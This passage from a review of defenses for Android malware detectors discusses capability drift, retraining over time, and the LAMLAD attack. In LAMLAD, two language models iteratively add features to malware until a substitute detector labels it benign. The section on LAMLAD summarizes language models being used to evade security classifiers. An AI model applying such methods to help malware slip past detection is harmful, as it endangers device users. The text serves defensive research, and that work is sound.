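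This explanation fits the 2018 Windows results, where networks trained on more distinct vectors usually resisted more attacks. But the policy is also the stronger attack, so the two training methods differ in more than variety. Training on equally large sets of examples, one varied and one repetitive, would isolate the effect of variety.

The attack with varied examples gave better training than the one with a narrow range. The experiment also did not train any detector on examples from both attacks. Combining them might help a detector such as HCC, or it might add little to what the policy already finds.

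### When the attacker gains new edits

In the experiments so far, the defender and attacker had the same pieces of code. McFadden and colleagues next trained the detectors with only half of the pieces, then gradually gave the attacker the rest. They call this *capability drift*.

When the attacker and defender had the same half of the pieces, the policy attack succeeded 8.7% of the time after policy training and 49.5% after APG training. Each later test gave the attacker another tenth of the full collection. Once the attacker had every piece, the success rates were 91.3% and 96.1%. Policy training remained better at every stage, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5.

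The detectors failed because the withheld pieces were missing from their training. When training included the full collection, the policy attack succeeded only 9.9% of the time, so it is possible to defend against those pieces.

Capability drift is a reason to prepare for more changes than attackers can currently make. Training on known edits covers only the vectors those edits can produce. Training on PAD's whole box also covers new pieces of code, provided that they switch on features the box already allows and the search finds the dangerous combinations.

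It is unclear whether box-based training would succeed. In Bostani and colleagues' experiments, allowing more changes in training often brought no benefit. McFadden and colleagues did not test PAD or a max mixture under capability drift, so we don't know how much a broader search would protect against new edits.

### Accuracy and retraining over time

Training against the policy initially lowered F1 on unaltered apps more than training against APG did. In the first month after training, the average F1 on these apps was 80.4% without adversarial training, 77.3% with APG training and 74.8% with policy training. The effect of policy training again varied widely between detectors, with SecSVM falling from 78.7% to 60.8% and DeepDrebin rising from 79.4% to 80.1%.

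Over three years, the order reversed, with an average F1 of 26.7% without adversarial training, 27.8% with APG training and 29.5% with policy training. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered examples helped most detectors recognize later malware. But all three scores are poor. Detectors trained on 2021 apps missed an average of 63.8% of malware from 2022 and 95% of malware from 2024, even though nobody had altered it to evade them.

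Defenders usually deal with this by retraining on recent apps. In this experiment, the detectors selected 400 apps each month that they were least certain about, and the defender added them to the training data with correct labels. This is called *active learning*. A robust version also ran one round of policy training on the new malware each month. The table gives averages over three years, in percent:

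| Training | F1 without an attack | White-box success | Label-only success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary, monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Policy training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Policy training, ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Policy training, robust monthly updates | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Updates using only ordinary apps restored much of the accuracy but reduced the robustness. Adding altered malware to each update preserved nearly all of both. A defender who hardens a detector once and then updates it only with ordinary apps may therefore lose some of the protection without noticing.

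The very low attack success rates call for some caution because the attacker used fixed policies from the original training period. Without updates, the policy-trained detectors let through only 0.1% of these attacks, but 9.9% when the attacker trained a new policy against them. The robust updates preserved resistance to the old attacks, but an attacker who also retrained each month would probably succeed more often.

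### Examples from language models

A detector may also face attacks that choose changes without using its gradients or scores. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025), in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, developed one called LAMLAD, which uses two language models. The *manipulator* adds one feature to a malicious app's feature list. The *analyzer* labels the new list without information about what changed, and explains its label. If the label is "malicious," the manipulator uses the explanation to add another feature or replace the last one. Both models can use Android's documentation.

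The process uses the analyzer as a substitute for the target detector, which it doesn't query. When given the documentation, the analyzer was about as accurate as the conventional detectors. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam tried all four pairings of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowing up to ten attempts per app. Success rates ranged from 86.21% to 97.52% against a linear SVM, boosted decision trees and a neural network. The attacks took about three to four attempts on average, so the finished examples contained only a few added features.

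The defense added 50 examples from each pairing, 200 in total, to a training set of about 32,000 apps. Retraining lowered the attack's success by an average of 31.42% for the SVM and 32.86% for the neural network. For the decision trees, the reductions ranged from 40.27% to 47.99%. This is a large effect for so few examples, but the SVM and the neural network still missed more than 60% of the altered malware on average.

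The examples used for retraining came from the test malware, and Lan and Nait-Abdesselam don't say whether they excluded those apps when they measured the improvement. The test set had about 4,000 malicious apps, so reusing 200 of them could directly account for only about five percentage points of the improvement. They also don't report how retraining affected false alarms.

The 200 examples came from four pairings, but the experiment didn't compare them with 200 examples from one pairing, so it doesn't show that pooling them helped. The experiment also tested only feature vectors. LAMLAD never removes a feature, which makes its changes more plausible, but Lan and Nait-Abdesselam did not build the altered apps or check that they ran.
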